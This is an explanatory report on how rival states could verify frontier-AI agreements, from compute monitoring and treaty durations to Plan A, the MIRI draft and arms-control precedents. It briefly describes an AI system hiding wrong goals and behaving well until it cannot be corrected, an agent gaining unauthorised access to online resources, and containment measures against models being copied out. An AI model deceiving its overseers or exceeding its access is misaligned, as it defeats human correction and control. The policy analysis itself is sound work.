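# How long agreements between rival states on frontier AI would need to last, and what monitoring them would cost

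## What would rival states have to check, and what have they agreed so far?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given date and the work of building their successors. Companies in the United States and China do most of that work, and both governments treat a lead in it as a strategic asset. The two states may still want to limit or pause it together one day, because some of the dangers would fall on both, such as AI that helps terrorists build weapons of mass destruction or AI that slips out of human control. But a state that restrains itself while its rival carries on may fall behind, so neither is likely to hold back unless it can tell whether the other is doing the same, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research institute RAND and co-authors that had not been peer reviewed.

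Verification is the process by which one party judges whether another is keeping an agreement. Monitoring is one part of that process, the ongoing collection of evidence from inspectors, instruments, records or satellites. No agreement that limits frontier AI exists, so nobody has yet done either in practice, and claims about how well they would work rest on proposals, models and comparisons with older treaties.

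### What inspectors can and cannot count

Developers train an AI model by adjusting billions of internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs improve. Training a frontier model takes so much arithmetic that it occupies thousands of specialised chips for months. Running the finished model for users, called inference, also needs chips. Compute means the chips, data centres and electricity used for both training and inference, and engineers measure amounts of calculation in FLOP (single arithmetic operations).

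Inspectors can count AI chips because they are physical objects. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a 2024 report by Scher and Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), recommends tracking chips rather than searching for secret data centres. The supply chain for AI chips is narrow, so a monitor can start tracking them at the factory. Secret data centres may be hard to find, and advances in distributed training, in which separate sites work on one model, increasingly let many modest data centres replace one large one.

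A count of chips also gives an upper bound on how much computation their owner can do with them. That bound is the number of chips multiplied by their speed, the share of that speed they reach in practice, and the time they run. For example, 10,000 chips that can each do 10^15 FLOP per second, running at 40 per cent of that speed, perform about 3 × 10^25 FLOP in ninety days. If the operator can account for 95 per cent of those chip-hours, about 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP remain unexplained. Whether a rival can accept that depends on how much computation a forbidden model would need.

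Developers need less and less compute to reach a given capability as their methods improve. This algorithmic progress gives inspectors nothing to count, since people can share a better training method in conversation. A trained model is a file that someone can copy, and running the copy takes far fewer chips than training the original did. Scher and Thiergart place algorithmic progress and distributed training among the core difficulties of verification.

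### Four kinds of arrangement

How much of this matters depends on what the states promise each other. The least demanding promise is an incident channel, through which each side warns the other when an AI system causes, or might cause, serious harm across the border. Neither side gives anything up, so there is little to verify. But Paul Triolo, a technology analyst at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, that both governments would first need to make their own companies report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on a threshold for telling the other country, and probably employ technical staff for the purpose. He thinks a likely trigger is an autonomous AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Such a channel costs little and can stay open indefinitely, but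 a government that hears nothing cannot tell whether nothing happened or the other side kept quiet.

Shared safety standards require more checking. Baker and colleagues give the example of a rule that developers must test each future frontier model for how much it widens access to weapons of mass destruction, and must deal with any unmanageable risk before releasing the model at scale. The checker has to establish that the tests took place, that the results are genuine, and that the model released is the one tested. This work peaks around each release and continues for as long as new models appear.

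Under a capability ceiling, the parties set an upper limit on how capable AI systems may be and can raise it together. This requires measuring capability, which is still a young science. Scher and Thiergart instead use a proxy, a limit on the amount of computation (measured in FLOP) in any one training run. That is easier to check but only loosely connected to danger, and Baker and colleagues caution that even a perfectly verified FLOP limit might not address the risk that worried the parties. Monitoring has to continue for as long as the ceiling stands, and each time the parties raise it, they must agree again on what counts as too capable.

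A full pause is an agreed stop to work that makes frontier AI more capable, with or without a date for restarting. Inspectors would have to establish that nobody is doing this work anywhere. Data centres could keep running existing models for users, so inspectors would have to tell permitted inference from forbidden training. Under a strict reading, small experiments and research on paper would also be breaches, and counting chips would not reveal them. Monitoring could not lapse even for a few months, because a state that cheated would gain on rivals that had stopped.

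### The two tasks of verification

Baker and colleagues divide verification into two tasks. The first is to show that declared compute is used as its owner says, by confirming that the models and their outputs were produced as claimed and that the models, data and code have the properties the rules require. The second is to show that there is no large undeclared use of compute, whether in hidden data centres, in large scattered collections of chips, or during spare hours at known sites.

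At a known data centre, the operator might keep a register of every job its chips perform. A verifier would pick some of those jobs and rerun parts of them, in a small computing facility that both sides trust not to leak secrets, to see whether the results match. Power meters or similar sensors would give an independent estimate of the chips' total work. The operator would then argue that the confirmed jobs account for nearly all of that total, leaving too few chip-hours for a violation. Scher and Thiergart call this last argument non-trivial for most methods, and they think the mutually trusted facility would itself be hard to achieve.

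Hidden compute is the harder problem, and it may be in another country. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, forecast that by the end of 2027 nearly a third of China's advanced compute would come from rented data centres overseas and another 7 per cent from smuggled chips, according to The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*. New American restrictions in November 2026 may lower both shares. On the original figures, inspectors who counted only lawfully held chips inside China would miss close to two-fifths of the compute available to Chinese developers. The countries that host the rented machines would also have to take part in the inspections.

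States would also have to decide how small a site is worth monitoring. Baker and colleagues deliberately consider only uses of thousands of AI chips for several months, which excludes ordinary business and university computing. Scher and Thiergart worry that a determined state could spread a forbidden training run over sites of around 5,000 chips each, and conclude that monitors may need to cover even relatively small data centres. A lower threshold catches more cheating but intrudes on many more people. The choice is not very pressing for safety standards, because most of the evidence concerns models that developers have declared, but a ceiling or a pause fails if monitors cannot find undeclared compute.

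### The tools, and how ready they are

Chip records trace each AI chip from factory to data centre, so that a missing one can be noticed. Inspectors can count chips and install cameras at declared sites, which are the data centres and chip factories that a state has reported and opened to monitoring. Instruments in data centres, such as power meters and taps on the cables between chips, help to show whether the machines are doing the work that the operator declared. Satellites, which are part of a state's own surveillance tools (its "national technical means"), can detect large construction projects, though Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a supplement to stronger evidence. Interviews with staff and protected channels for whistleblowers can expose false declarations that checks on the hardware miss.

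Baker and colleagues also include ordinary intelligence work and security features inside the chips. They sort the main tools into six largely independent layers, and they think any one of them, if fully built, could verify compliance on its own. Having several layers means that a state trying to cheat would have to defeat all of them at once.

Chips that train a model together must constantly exchange large volumes of data about their adjustments to the model, whereas chips that answer users' questions mostly send out text. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest putting chips in groups of, say, 128, with fast connections within each group and a very slow connection to the outside. A group could still serve users but would be poorly suited to joining a large training run. Inspectors would need physical access to confirm the wiring, but would not have to read any code.

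Inspections, interviews and whistleblower programmes need little new technology. Scher and Thiergart say most of the other methods need years of research, though they think engineers could design and test one kind of tamper-resistant add-on for existing chips in less than two years. Researchers at the Oxford Martin School concluded in July 2025 that, with serious effort, states could be able to verify compliance with rules on data centres within a few years. Baker and colleagues are also hopeful, but warn that a cheating state could probably get around the chip-based and instrument-based checks until research advances substantially. These are expert estimates, and many of the devices do not exist yet, so no one has tested them against a state trying to fool them.

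Inspectors need less monitoring technology if they can walk through a data centre and see what it is running. An agreement made soon, before that technology is ready, would therefore probably mean letting a rival's inspectors close to valuable commercial and military secrets. A later agreement could rely on devices that reveal less, but waiting has a downside if frontier AI keeps advancing in the meantime.

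### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The existing arrangements between the United States and China are at the mild end of this range. The two governments held a first dialogue on AI during trade talks in New York and Washington on 20–23 September 2026, led by Vice-Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to a Chinese Commerce Ministry statement in Wallstreetcn's *商务部美大司负责人解读第八轮中美经贸磋商成果* (2026). After President Xi Jinping's state visit that week, the Chinese state news agency Xinhua announced in *Urgent* (2026) a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with another round in November, and a communication channel for AI-related incidents. The White House described the same two things but calls the technology "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term. Neither announcement mentions inspection or any limit on development. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out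 in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each side would tell the other.

On 10 November, Bessent set out modest aims for the dialogue. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) lists an exchange of testing methods and a direct line for alerts about serious incidents. UDN, a Taiwanese news outlet, reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that both sides had confirmed the November round for the 27th. No account of the session or its results had come to light by 28 November, so it is unconfirmed whether it took place. UDN also describes the September commitment as one to meet within the fourth quarter, which is a looser deadline than the end of November date given by the Commerce Ministry.

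Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should start without human involvement. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement from the talks included this. According to *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, on the Czech site Centrum.cz, China's foreign ministry spoke only of keeping AI under human control and named no limits on military systems. The article also raised the question of whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). The agreement is a statement of intent, and compliance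 would be hard to check because the evidence would be inside military command systems.

Further agreements may not come soon. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, said the September results may already be close to the most the relationship allows, VOA reported. Trump opposes international controls on AI. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent abroad, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The AI dialogue is also part of the two countries' trade consultations. Their truce on tariffs and export controls expires on 10 January 2027 unless they extend it again, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban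 on export of critical minerals* (2026). The end of the truce would not automatically end the AI dialogue, but the same officials lead the dialogue and the trade consultations.

### Three lengths of time

People who ask whether an AI agreement "would last" may mean any of three lengths of time. One is how long the agreement is needed, which depends on the danger. Perhaps it is needed until researchers know how to keep more capable systems under control, or until governments have built institutions to manage them. Detailed proposals such as Plan A and MIRI's draft agreement have to start from some view of how long that will take.

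Another is how long the parties can verify the agreement. Better instruments lengthen this period, while cheaper training methods and hidden chips shorten it. The Oxford Martin finding is about when checking could begin, so it is little help in estimating how many years checking would keep working.

Politics mostly determines how long an agreement is likely to hold before a party leaves or stops complying. Governments change, rivals quarrel over other matters, and one side may come to believe that the other is cheating or that it could win. The term written into the agreement doesn't settle any of these. A fixed-term agreement expires on a set date unless the parties renew it, and an open-ended one runs until a party withdraws, but either can collapse early or outlast its purpose.

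Suppose the world needs a ten-year pause, but monitoring tools give reliable answers for only six years and political will lasts only three. The pause then ends seven years early, and better sensors would help only if a party left because it doubted the other's compliance. If political will lasts all ten years but the tools still fail after six, neither government can check the other's compliance for the last four years. A covert project, meaning AI development that one party hides in breach of the agreement, could then grow while the agreement appears to be working.

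## How long would an agreement on frontier AI need to last?

An agreement needs to last until it has done what the parties signed it for. Governments that only want their regulators to catch up with the newest models might need one for a year. Governments that want to hold back AI nobody can control need one until researchers learn how to control it, which could take a few years or several decades. Rules for testing new models have no end point, because companies keep releasing them. Apart from the incident channel that Washington and Beijing announced in September 2026, these arrangements exist only as proposals, and the lengths given for them are the judgements of the people who proposed them.

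### An extra year or two

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed the shortest period. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) argues for slowing frontier development to gain "an extra year or two". He wants AI companies to host outside evaluators, the industry to coordinate its pace, and governments to cooperate. It is easy to verify when a period set in years has ended, but it may end before anyone has made AI safe.

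An agreement among a small group of countries could perhaps gain a couple of years. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both stopped but nobody restrained other countries, they estimate that the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. These are rough estimates of the time needed to reach the 2025 frontier, which may still be some way from dangerous AI.

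Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team at the AI Futures Project writes detailed scenarios about AI, doubts that a year is enough. He expects developers to need several halts to align an AI system, which means getting it to pursue the goals its makers intend. In a July 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, he said they might have to reassess a system or restart its training with a different design, and that these delays add up. Safer methods may also take longer to run.

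### Plan A: about a decade

That month Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, published its own proposal, *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at all cognitive tasks, from 2030 to 2040. The group recommends this course, which it calls Plan A, but puts the chance of something like it happening at 5 to 20 per cent, according to 80,000 Hours. Thomas Larsen, a co-author, wants development to take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year", according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

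In the scenario, the two countries make their deal in 2029, when AI systems are close to automating AI research. The scenario treats an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems improve their successors faster than people can follow, as a danger. Both governments declare their compute, and training of new models pauses worldwide while data centres go on serving users. This first pause gives negotiators time to work out lasting rules. Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) says the devices for monitoring data centres would take one or two years to get ready. Alexander, a blogger, wrote a small part of the scenario and supports it.

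In the scenario, training resumes in the early 2030s under a capability ceiling, which the two countries raise at the same time and by the same amount. Companies must publish how they train their models and let outsiders see what happens in their research data centres. The slow rise is meant to give safety research time to keep up, and the openness lets other companies and countries reach the same level, so that nobody holds a decisive lead. The rise is slow compared with an intelligence explosion, but economic growth still reaches about 85 per cent by 2032–33.

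In this scenario, the parties pause again in 2035, with AI at roughly the level of the best human experts. Such systems are capable enough to do most research but still weak enough to contain in guarded data centres. Independently trained AIs watch one another, and connections to the outside are so slow that copying a model out would take decades. The first task is to produce honest, cooperative AIs that can do research. Vast numbers of them then work on the harder problem of aligning AIs more capable than themselves. By 2036–37 only 8 per cent of Americans have jobs, so governments would have to maintain the agreement through enormous social upheaval.

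In the story, researchers are confident enough to restart by 2040. Governments give aligned AI systems the final say over a few matters, such as whether anyone may launch nuclear weapons, while humans continue to make ordinary policy. Superintelligence follows soon after. Alexander explains that the ending is quick for the sake of the story. He thinks that if the AIs advised waiting until 2100, people should wait.

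Plan A allows the second pause to continue indefinitely if alignment remains unsolved, so 2040 is not an expiry date. The scenario assumes that five years are enough, but Alexander, one of the plan's supporters, describes this phase as lasting around ten years.

The authors would still rather not wait much longer. They worry that the deal would break down, that a covert project would catch up using hidden chips, or that algorithmic progress would let forbidden training run on too little computing power to monitor. Alexander adds that AI might help prevent other disasters, such as nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, and that the world remains exposed to them while it waits. He thinks this is a reason to delay for decades at most.

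His test is whether one more year of delay removes more danger than it adds. Suppose, using invented numbers, that restarting today carries a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe, safety research halves that risk every five years, and other disasters that AI could have prevented add 0.2 percentage points of risk a year. The first year of delay removes about 2.6 points, far more than it adds. After about 19 years, another year removes less than the 0.2 points it adds. If research halves the risk only every ten years, this happens after about 28 years. Slower research therefore means the agreement should last longer, but only up to a point. If the risk took 70 years to halve, even the first year of delay would add slightly more danger than it removed.

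### The MIRI draft: until it is safe

Scher and colleagues, of MIRI's Technical Governance Team, do not specify how many years an agreement would need to last. Under the draft treaty they published in November 2025, states would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, slightly less than developers used for models near the frontier in August 2025. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would have to approve runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. States would also ban research that leads towards superintelligence, and move any group of AI chips with more computing power than sixteen Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, into monitored facilities.

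The draft agreement would have unlimited duration, with a review conference every three years. An Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, could amend the text by consensus, while other states could only recommend amendments. A technical body could propose changes to the FLOP limits, and its director could make urgent changes lasting thirty days, but either Council member could veto them.

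A state could withdraw from the treaty if it decided that extraordinary events had endangered its supreme interests. It would have to give twelve months' notice and, during that time, surrender or permanently disable its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment. Other states could still use sabotage or military force against it after it left if they had credible evidence that it was trying to build superintelligence. On paper, the halt would therefore still apply to a state that left the treaty, but a major power that had decided to leave might not surrender or disable its chips first.

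The duration article contains no test for ending the halt. Scher and colleagues suggest some conditions in their commentary and call the details open to debate. Alignment researchers might need a several-year record of solving the problems they set out to solve, and experts would have to agree that the researchers' methods work for superintelligence. Governments would need strong controls against misuse and the spread of dangerous systems. Development might then restart in a single project under global monitoring. World leaders could add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power.

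They expect that all this could take decades. A five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, they write, but might not be enough. Since nobody knows how hard alignment is, they would prepare for a long halt and let leaders shorten it if those leaders later judge that acceptable. This is a sensible way to deal with uncertainty about the research, but it does less to address the possibility that political support runs out before the research is done. They accept that the agreement may not last as long as the world needs it.

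### Arrangements with no natural end

Governments would probably want to keep safety standards for new models even if researchers solved alignment, because people could still misuse an obedient system. An incident channel has to stay open because nobody knows when something will go wrong.

These arrangements are easier to sustain than a halt because they require less of states, but they also add little delay. A testing rule delays only the models that fail, and a hotline delays none. Scher and colleagues include hotlines among the steps governments could take now, and they sketch a staged path to their full treaty that starts with transparency and confidence-building. A channel set up for that purpose could stay open during and after the halt.

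### Can anyone verify that AI has become safe?

Inspectors can count chips, but they have no instrument that measures whether a future AI system will be safe. Kokotajlo thinks the main difficulty is that failures can stay hidden. A capable system with the wrong goals might realise that its makers would correct it, and behave well until they no longer could. Testers would then see the same good results whether the system was safe or only pretending to be.

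The MIRI conditions replace this question with ones that outsiders can check, such as whether researchers have a good record and whether experts agree. But during a halt, researchers could build that record only on existing systems and smaller new ones. Scher and colleagues expect much harder problems to appear only in more capable systems, so the evidence for restarting would come from systems that may not have those problems yet.

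Plan A would produce better evidence, because researchers could study AI much closer to superintelligence. But such AI would exist in large numbers before anyone fully trusted it. Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15 per cent even if the world follows Plan A.

In practice, an agreement that lasts "until it is safe" would last until the people with authority to restart believe it is safe. The parties could make this less arbitrary by agreeing in advance on conditions that each can check, such as a minimum number of years, named tests, or results that both countries' scientists have reproduced. They could then tell whether a party asking to restart had done what it promised, although meeting the conditions would not prove that AI was safe.

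### Who could block a restart?

The answer depends on what happens if the parties disagree about when to end the agreement. Either state can end a fixed-term slowdown by refusing to renew it. Under an open-ended halt like the one in the MIRI draft, restrictions stay until both Council members agree to lift them, so either can keep them in place. A state that was behind in AI might use that power to gain time to catch up, whatever it thought about safety. A state that was convinced AI had become safe but could not persuade the other would have to keep waiting or leave the agreement.

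Plan A also requires both countries to agree whenever they raise the ceiling. As a cruder veto, each country would be able to destroy the other's new data centres if the deal broke down. The plan suggests remote kill switches, or building American data centres in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, where the rival could more easily seize them. Kokotajlo acknowledged to 80,000 Hours that the same power would give other countries a say over the restart. If they expected the United States to build superintelligence and then dominate the world, they could destroy the chips first. To prevent that, Washington would have to convince them that the AI was under control and that its goals were reasonably good for them.

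Beijing could accept every technical result and still object to whose values the system had. The most sceptical state with a veto would decide how long the agreement lasted, and safety research could not settle all of that state's doubts, because some would be about power.

### What if the safety research finishes late?

After a slowdown of one or two years, development would speed up again even if the research was unfinished, unless the parties agreed to extend the slowdown. Under Plan A and the MIRI draft, the restrictions would stay in place, but waiting would become more dangerous over time. Scher and colleagues foresee that leaders may have to choose between keeping the agreement while a covert project might be moving towards superintelligence, and ending it to build superintelligence themselves before they are ready.

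A late collapse could also be worse than an early one. Plan A lets countries keep building data centres, so its parties would have far more chips after several years than at the start. Kokotajlo estimates that a renewed race could begin with ten or even a hundred times as much compute as the race the deal had stopped, and would go correspondingly faster. He proposes destroying the new data centres, but expects difficult negotiations over who gets the power to do it. If that arrangement failed, the agreement would have provided years of research but left much less time to react when it ended.

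Some people sympathetic to Plan A would avoid this by limiting chips instead. Tom Davidson, one of its critics, proposes letting companies improve their methods while banning new data centres, which would take a long time to build if the deal collapsed. In the discussion under the AI Futures Project's announcement, a contributor to the scenario gave a personal guess that tight limits on the supply of compute could gain 15 to 30 years on their own, though methods would still improve. Kokotajlo finds the idea reasonable but points out that governments can't uninvent an algorithm the way they can destroy a data centre.

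### Plan A and Plan S

The AI Futures Project calls the main alternative to Plan A "Plan S", a stop to frontier AI development that lasts much longer or has no set end. The project is not hostile to this idea. It thinks a good version would stop development for several years, let the world plan, and then resume, according to a passage quoted in *a short summary of ai 2040 plan a*. That is close to Plan A, and the disagreement is mostly about what to do in the early years of the agreement.

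Under Plan A, people use those years to build more capable AI and put it to work on alignment. Kokotajlo thinks human researchers alone would probably need more than a decade to do this work. He finds it plausible that it would take a few years with a billion trustworthy AI researchers thinking a hundred times faster than people. If the deal collapsed early, the world would at least have the AI researchers' results. Under Plan S, it would have only what human researchers had achieved, but the existing AI would be less dangerous.

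Scher and colleagues doubt that AI can provide this help safely. Early systems may be too weak to solve the problem, and more capable ones may be too dangerous to trust with it. Plan A also requires regulators to decide repeatedly how much more capability is safe, whereas under Plan S they mostly have to keep refusing increases. Plan S's simpler rule is an advantage if regulators are likely to make mistakes.

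Supporters of a long stop still have to explain what people would do with the extra decades. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement proposed raising human intelligence, so that wiser people could decide whether to build superintelligence at all. A member of the project replied that enhanced people might build it faster. He thought raising the whole population's intelligence would almost certainly take more than 30 years, and probably more than 60. He suggested that better public debate, reliable lie detectors, and a rule that developers must prove their systems safe could come sooner.

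Plan S is therefore better if an agreement can last for decades and more capable AI would either add little to safety research or add more danger than help. Plan A is better if agreements tend to collapse and people can safely get useful research out of AI at about the level of human experts. The authors lean towards Plan A because they expect a halt to break down, but they say Plan S might prove better.

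| Proposal | Length | End condition | What monitors must watch throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's slowdown | An extra year or two | The time runs out | The pace of development at leading AI companies |
| Plan A | About a decade (2029 to 2040 in the scenario), longer if alignment remains unsolved | Very high confidence that more capable AI will be aligned | Chip production, data centres, AI research, and whether systems stay under the current ceiling |
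| Plan S | Several years at least, possibly decades or indefinitely | Broad agreement that it is safe to resume, if the parties intend to resume at all | Chips and any attempt to train more capable AI |
| MIRI draft | Unlimited, possibly decades | The United States and China agree to lift the restrictions; suggested grounds include a long record of success in alignment research | Chip production, clusters above 16 H100-equivalents, training runs above 10^22 FLOP, and banned research |
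| Safety standards | No natural end | None | Tests of each new frontier model, and whether developers release the model they tested |
| Incident channel | No natural end | None | Serious incidents, which each government must learn about from its own companies |

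## How long have arms control agreements lasted, and what ended them?

The proposals for frontier AI call for restraint lasting from an extra year to several decades. Rival states have kept arms control treaties for that long, though seldom with on-site inspections throughout. The ban on biological weapons is more than fifty years old and has never had inspectors. The nuclear treaties under which Washington and Moscow inspected each other lasted between fifteen and thirty-one years, but the inspections lasted at most fifteen.

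| Agreement | In force | Duration clause | Verification | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty | Oct 1972 – Jun 2002 | Unlimited; six months' notice to leave | National technical means only | The United States withdrew to build missile defences |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty | Jun 1988 – Aug 2019 | Unlimited; six months' notice | National technical means throughout; inspections 1988–2001 | The United States withdrew after accusing Russia of a breach |
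| START I | Dec 1994 – Dec 2009 | Fifteen years, renewable five years at a time | Inspections and resident monitors until expiry | Expired |
| New START | Feb 2011 – Feb 2026 | Ten years, plus at most five | Inspections until 2020; data exchanges until 2023 | Expired |
| Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) Treaty | Since Nov 1992, but now suspended by NATO members | Unlimited; 150 days' notice | Inspections and data exchanges; Russia stopped taking part in Dec 2007 | Russia left in Nov 2023 |
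| Open Skies Treaty | Since Jan 2002 | Unlimited; six months' notice | Observation flights over members' territory | Continues without the United States (left Nov 2020) and Russia (left Dec 2021) |
| Iran nuclear deal | Jan 2016 – autumn 2025 | Limits with staggered end dates; "termination day" on 18 Oct 2025 | International inspectors | The United States left in May 2018; UN sanctions returned in Sep 2025 |
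| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) | Since Mar 1970 | Twenty-five years, then indefinite from 1995; three months' notice | International inspections in states without nuclear weapons | Continues; North Korea left in 2003 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) | Since Apr 1997 | Unlimited; ninety days' notice | International inspections | Continues |
| Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) | Since Mar 1975 | Unlimited; three months' notice | None | Continues |

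A treaty can remain in force for many years after inspections end. INF inspections ended after thirteen years, but the treaty lasted another eighteen. New START had inspections for about nine of its fifteen years. START I was the only one of the three nuclear treaties with mutual inspections to keep them until it ended. Russia stopped taking part in the CFE Treaty, which limited tanks, artillery and aircraft in Europe, sixteen years before it formally left.

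The years in which a treaty was monitored are the better comparison for an AI agreement, because a rival gains little reassurance from a promise it cannot check. Plan A would need about eleven years of continuous monitoring. Monitoring lasted that long under INF and START I but not under New START. A halt of several decades would need monitoring to last longer than it did under any of the three.

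International inspectorates have done better. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has inspected under the NPT since the 1970s, although the treaty requires inspections only in states without nuclear weapons. The CWC is a closer match for AI, since the United States, Russia and China all accept inspections under it. But chemical weapons gave them much less of an advantage than frontier AI might.

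### How duration clauses work

A fixed term lets the parties commit for a period they can foresee, and lets a government leave at the end without accusing anyone. But both sides must agree to continue the treaty by a set date. START I expired in December 2009 and its replacement took effect only in February 2011, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. For fourteen months, neither the United States nor Russia could inspect the other's strategic weapons, even though relations were fairly good and both wanted a successor.

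The New START Treaty set a term of ten years and allowed an extension of up to five. After that the parties would need a new agreement, even if the old one was working well.

An open-ended treaty continues by default, and a government that wants to leave has to announce it, give reasons and wait. Under the INF text, reproduced in the U.S. State Department's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty)*, a party could withdraw if it decided that "extraordinary events" had jeopardised its supreme interests. It had to describe those events and give six months' notice, but it alone judged whether they had happened. The clause therefore gives the other side time to respond but does little to stop a determined government. The withdrawal clauses in MIRI's draft agreement and in a similar draft treaty from If Anyone Builds It (*Article XV*) follow this model but require twelve months' notice.

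The NPT began with a trial period of twenty-five years because several states were unwilling to give up nuclear weapons permanently under an untested treaty. Negotiators agreed that a conference would then decide whether to extend it indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. In 1995 the members extended it indefinitely, alongside promises on disarmament and more thorough reviews. After that, states without nuclear weapons could no longer threaten to let the treaty lapse if the nuclear powers broke those promises.

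A majority of NPT members could decide for all of them whether to extend the treaty past its trial period. If two rivals copied that clause for an AI agreement, either could refuse to extend it, but they would at least have years of evidence about whether the monitoring worked.

Indefinite duration has helped keep the NPT in force, and no state has left since North Korea in 2003. But its members still disagree, and the 2026 review conference was the third in a row to end without an agreed text, according to *Looking Beyond the NPT Review Conference* (Wan, 2026). Wan, who directs research on weapons of mass destruction at the Stockholm peace institute SIPRI, thinks the danger is that the treaty "simply fades into irrelevance".

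### INF: thirteen years of inspectors, then a dispute

The INF Treaty banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By May 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union had destroyed 2,692 of them, about two-thirds of them Soviet. Inspectors counted the declared missiles in the first ninety days and then watched the destruction. They could also return to current and former declared sites at short notice, up to twenty times a year at first, then fifteen, then ten, which allowed each side 185 such visits over thirteen years. The United States carried out 540 inspections of all kinds, according to a 2001 text from the State Department's International Information Programs office.

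The treaty also stationed inspectors at factory gates. The Soviet plant at Votkinsk assembled the SS-25, a permitted long-range missile, and American negotiators feared that a banned SS-20 might leave the plant inside an SS-25 canister. Up to thirty American inspectors therefore lived beside the plant and checked what left it. Eight times a year they could choose a missile at random and have its canister opened, according to a Federation of American Scientists account. For reciprocity, Soviet inspectors received the same right at a plant in Magna, Utah.

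Monitoring under the INF Treaty ended on schedule. The negotiators had allowed three years for destroying the missiles and ten more for checking that nobody replaced them. The Arms Control Association's *Agreement to End INF Inspections Signed* reported that in December 2000 the parties signed arrangements to end factory monitoring at midnight on 31 May 2001. The Russian inspectors left Utah, but an American team stayed at Votkinsk under START I, which allowed monitoring of the plant until that treaty expired in 2009. From 2001, each side judged compliance with the INF ban using its own intelligence and the data the parties exchanged every six months.

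In 2014 the United States declared that Russia had broken the INF Treaty by developing a ground-launched cruise missile, which it later identified as the 9M729. The treaty's inspections had ended by then, but they might well have missed this missile even if they had continued. The resident inspectors watched for particular ballistic missiles, and the short-notice visits covered only sites on the treaty's lists. A cruise missile built and tested elsewhere would have escaped both. An AI agreement that opened only declared data centres to inspection would similarly leave undeclared ones unchecked.

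American intelligence eventually found the Russian missile, but the parties to the INF Treaty had no means of settling the dispute over it. Russia denied violating the treaty and accused the United States of its own breaches, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Withdrawal from the INF Treaty*. The treaty's commission gave the parties a place to talk, but it had no judge who could rule on the evidence.

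The dispute over Russia's compliance with the INF Treaty lasted five years. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*, the United States announced diplomatic, military and economic measures in December 2017 to bring Russia back into compliance, but ten months later President Trump said he would leave the treaty. On 4 December 2018, according to the official chronology in the U.S. Department of Defense's *INF Treaty*, the United States found Russia in "material breach" and gave it sixty days to comply. Both countries suspended their obligations early in 2019, and the American withdrawal took effect on 2 August that year.

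A detected breach was therefore the stated cause, and probably the main one, but politics also affected the response. Trump had also complained that China, which had never joined, could build such missiles freely. An earlier Soviet breach did not end the ABM Treaty. In 1983 American satellites spotted a large radar near Krasnoyarsk that the treaty did not allow. The United States protested for years but stayed in the treaty, and in 1989 the Soviet Union admitted the violation and agreed to dismantle the radar. By then the Soviet government wanted better relations with the United States.

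### New START: renewed, suspended and expired

New START limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, under its counting rules, and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Inspectors could visit bases to check the declared numbers, and other sites to check weapons in storage and confirm that old ones were gone. The preamble called for a system "simplified, and made less costly" than START I's, and unlike START I, the treaty had no resident monitors at factories. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) suggests that greater trust between the two countries and the expense of permanent monitoring may explain the change.

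In 2020 the two countries agreed to suspend inspections because of the pandemic. On 3 February 2021, two days before the treaty would have expired, they extended it for the full five years. They presumably expected inspections to resume soon, but none took place during the extension.

Russia formally barred New START inspections in August 2022, six months after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. In January 2023 the United States found Russia in non-compliance for refusing to reschedule inspections and for failing to meet in the treaty's commission. In February Russia suspended its participation, including data exchanges. Better inspection equipment would not have satisfied Russia's two conditions for returning, which, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*, were that Washington end its support for Ukraine and that Britain and France join the arms control talks.

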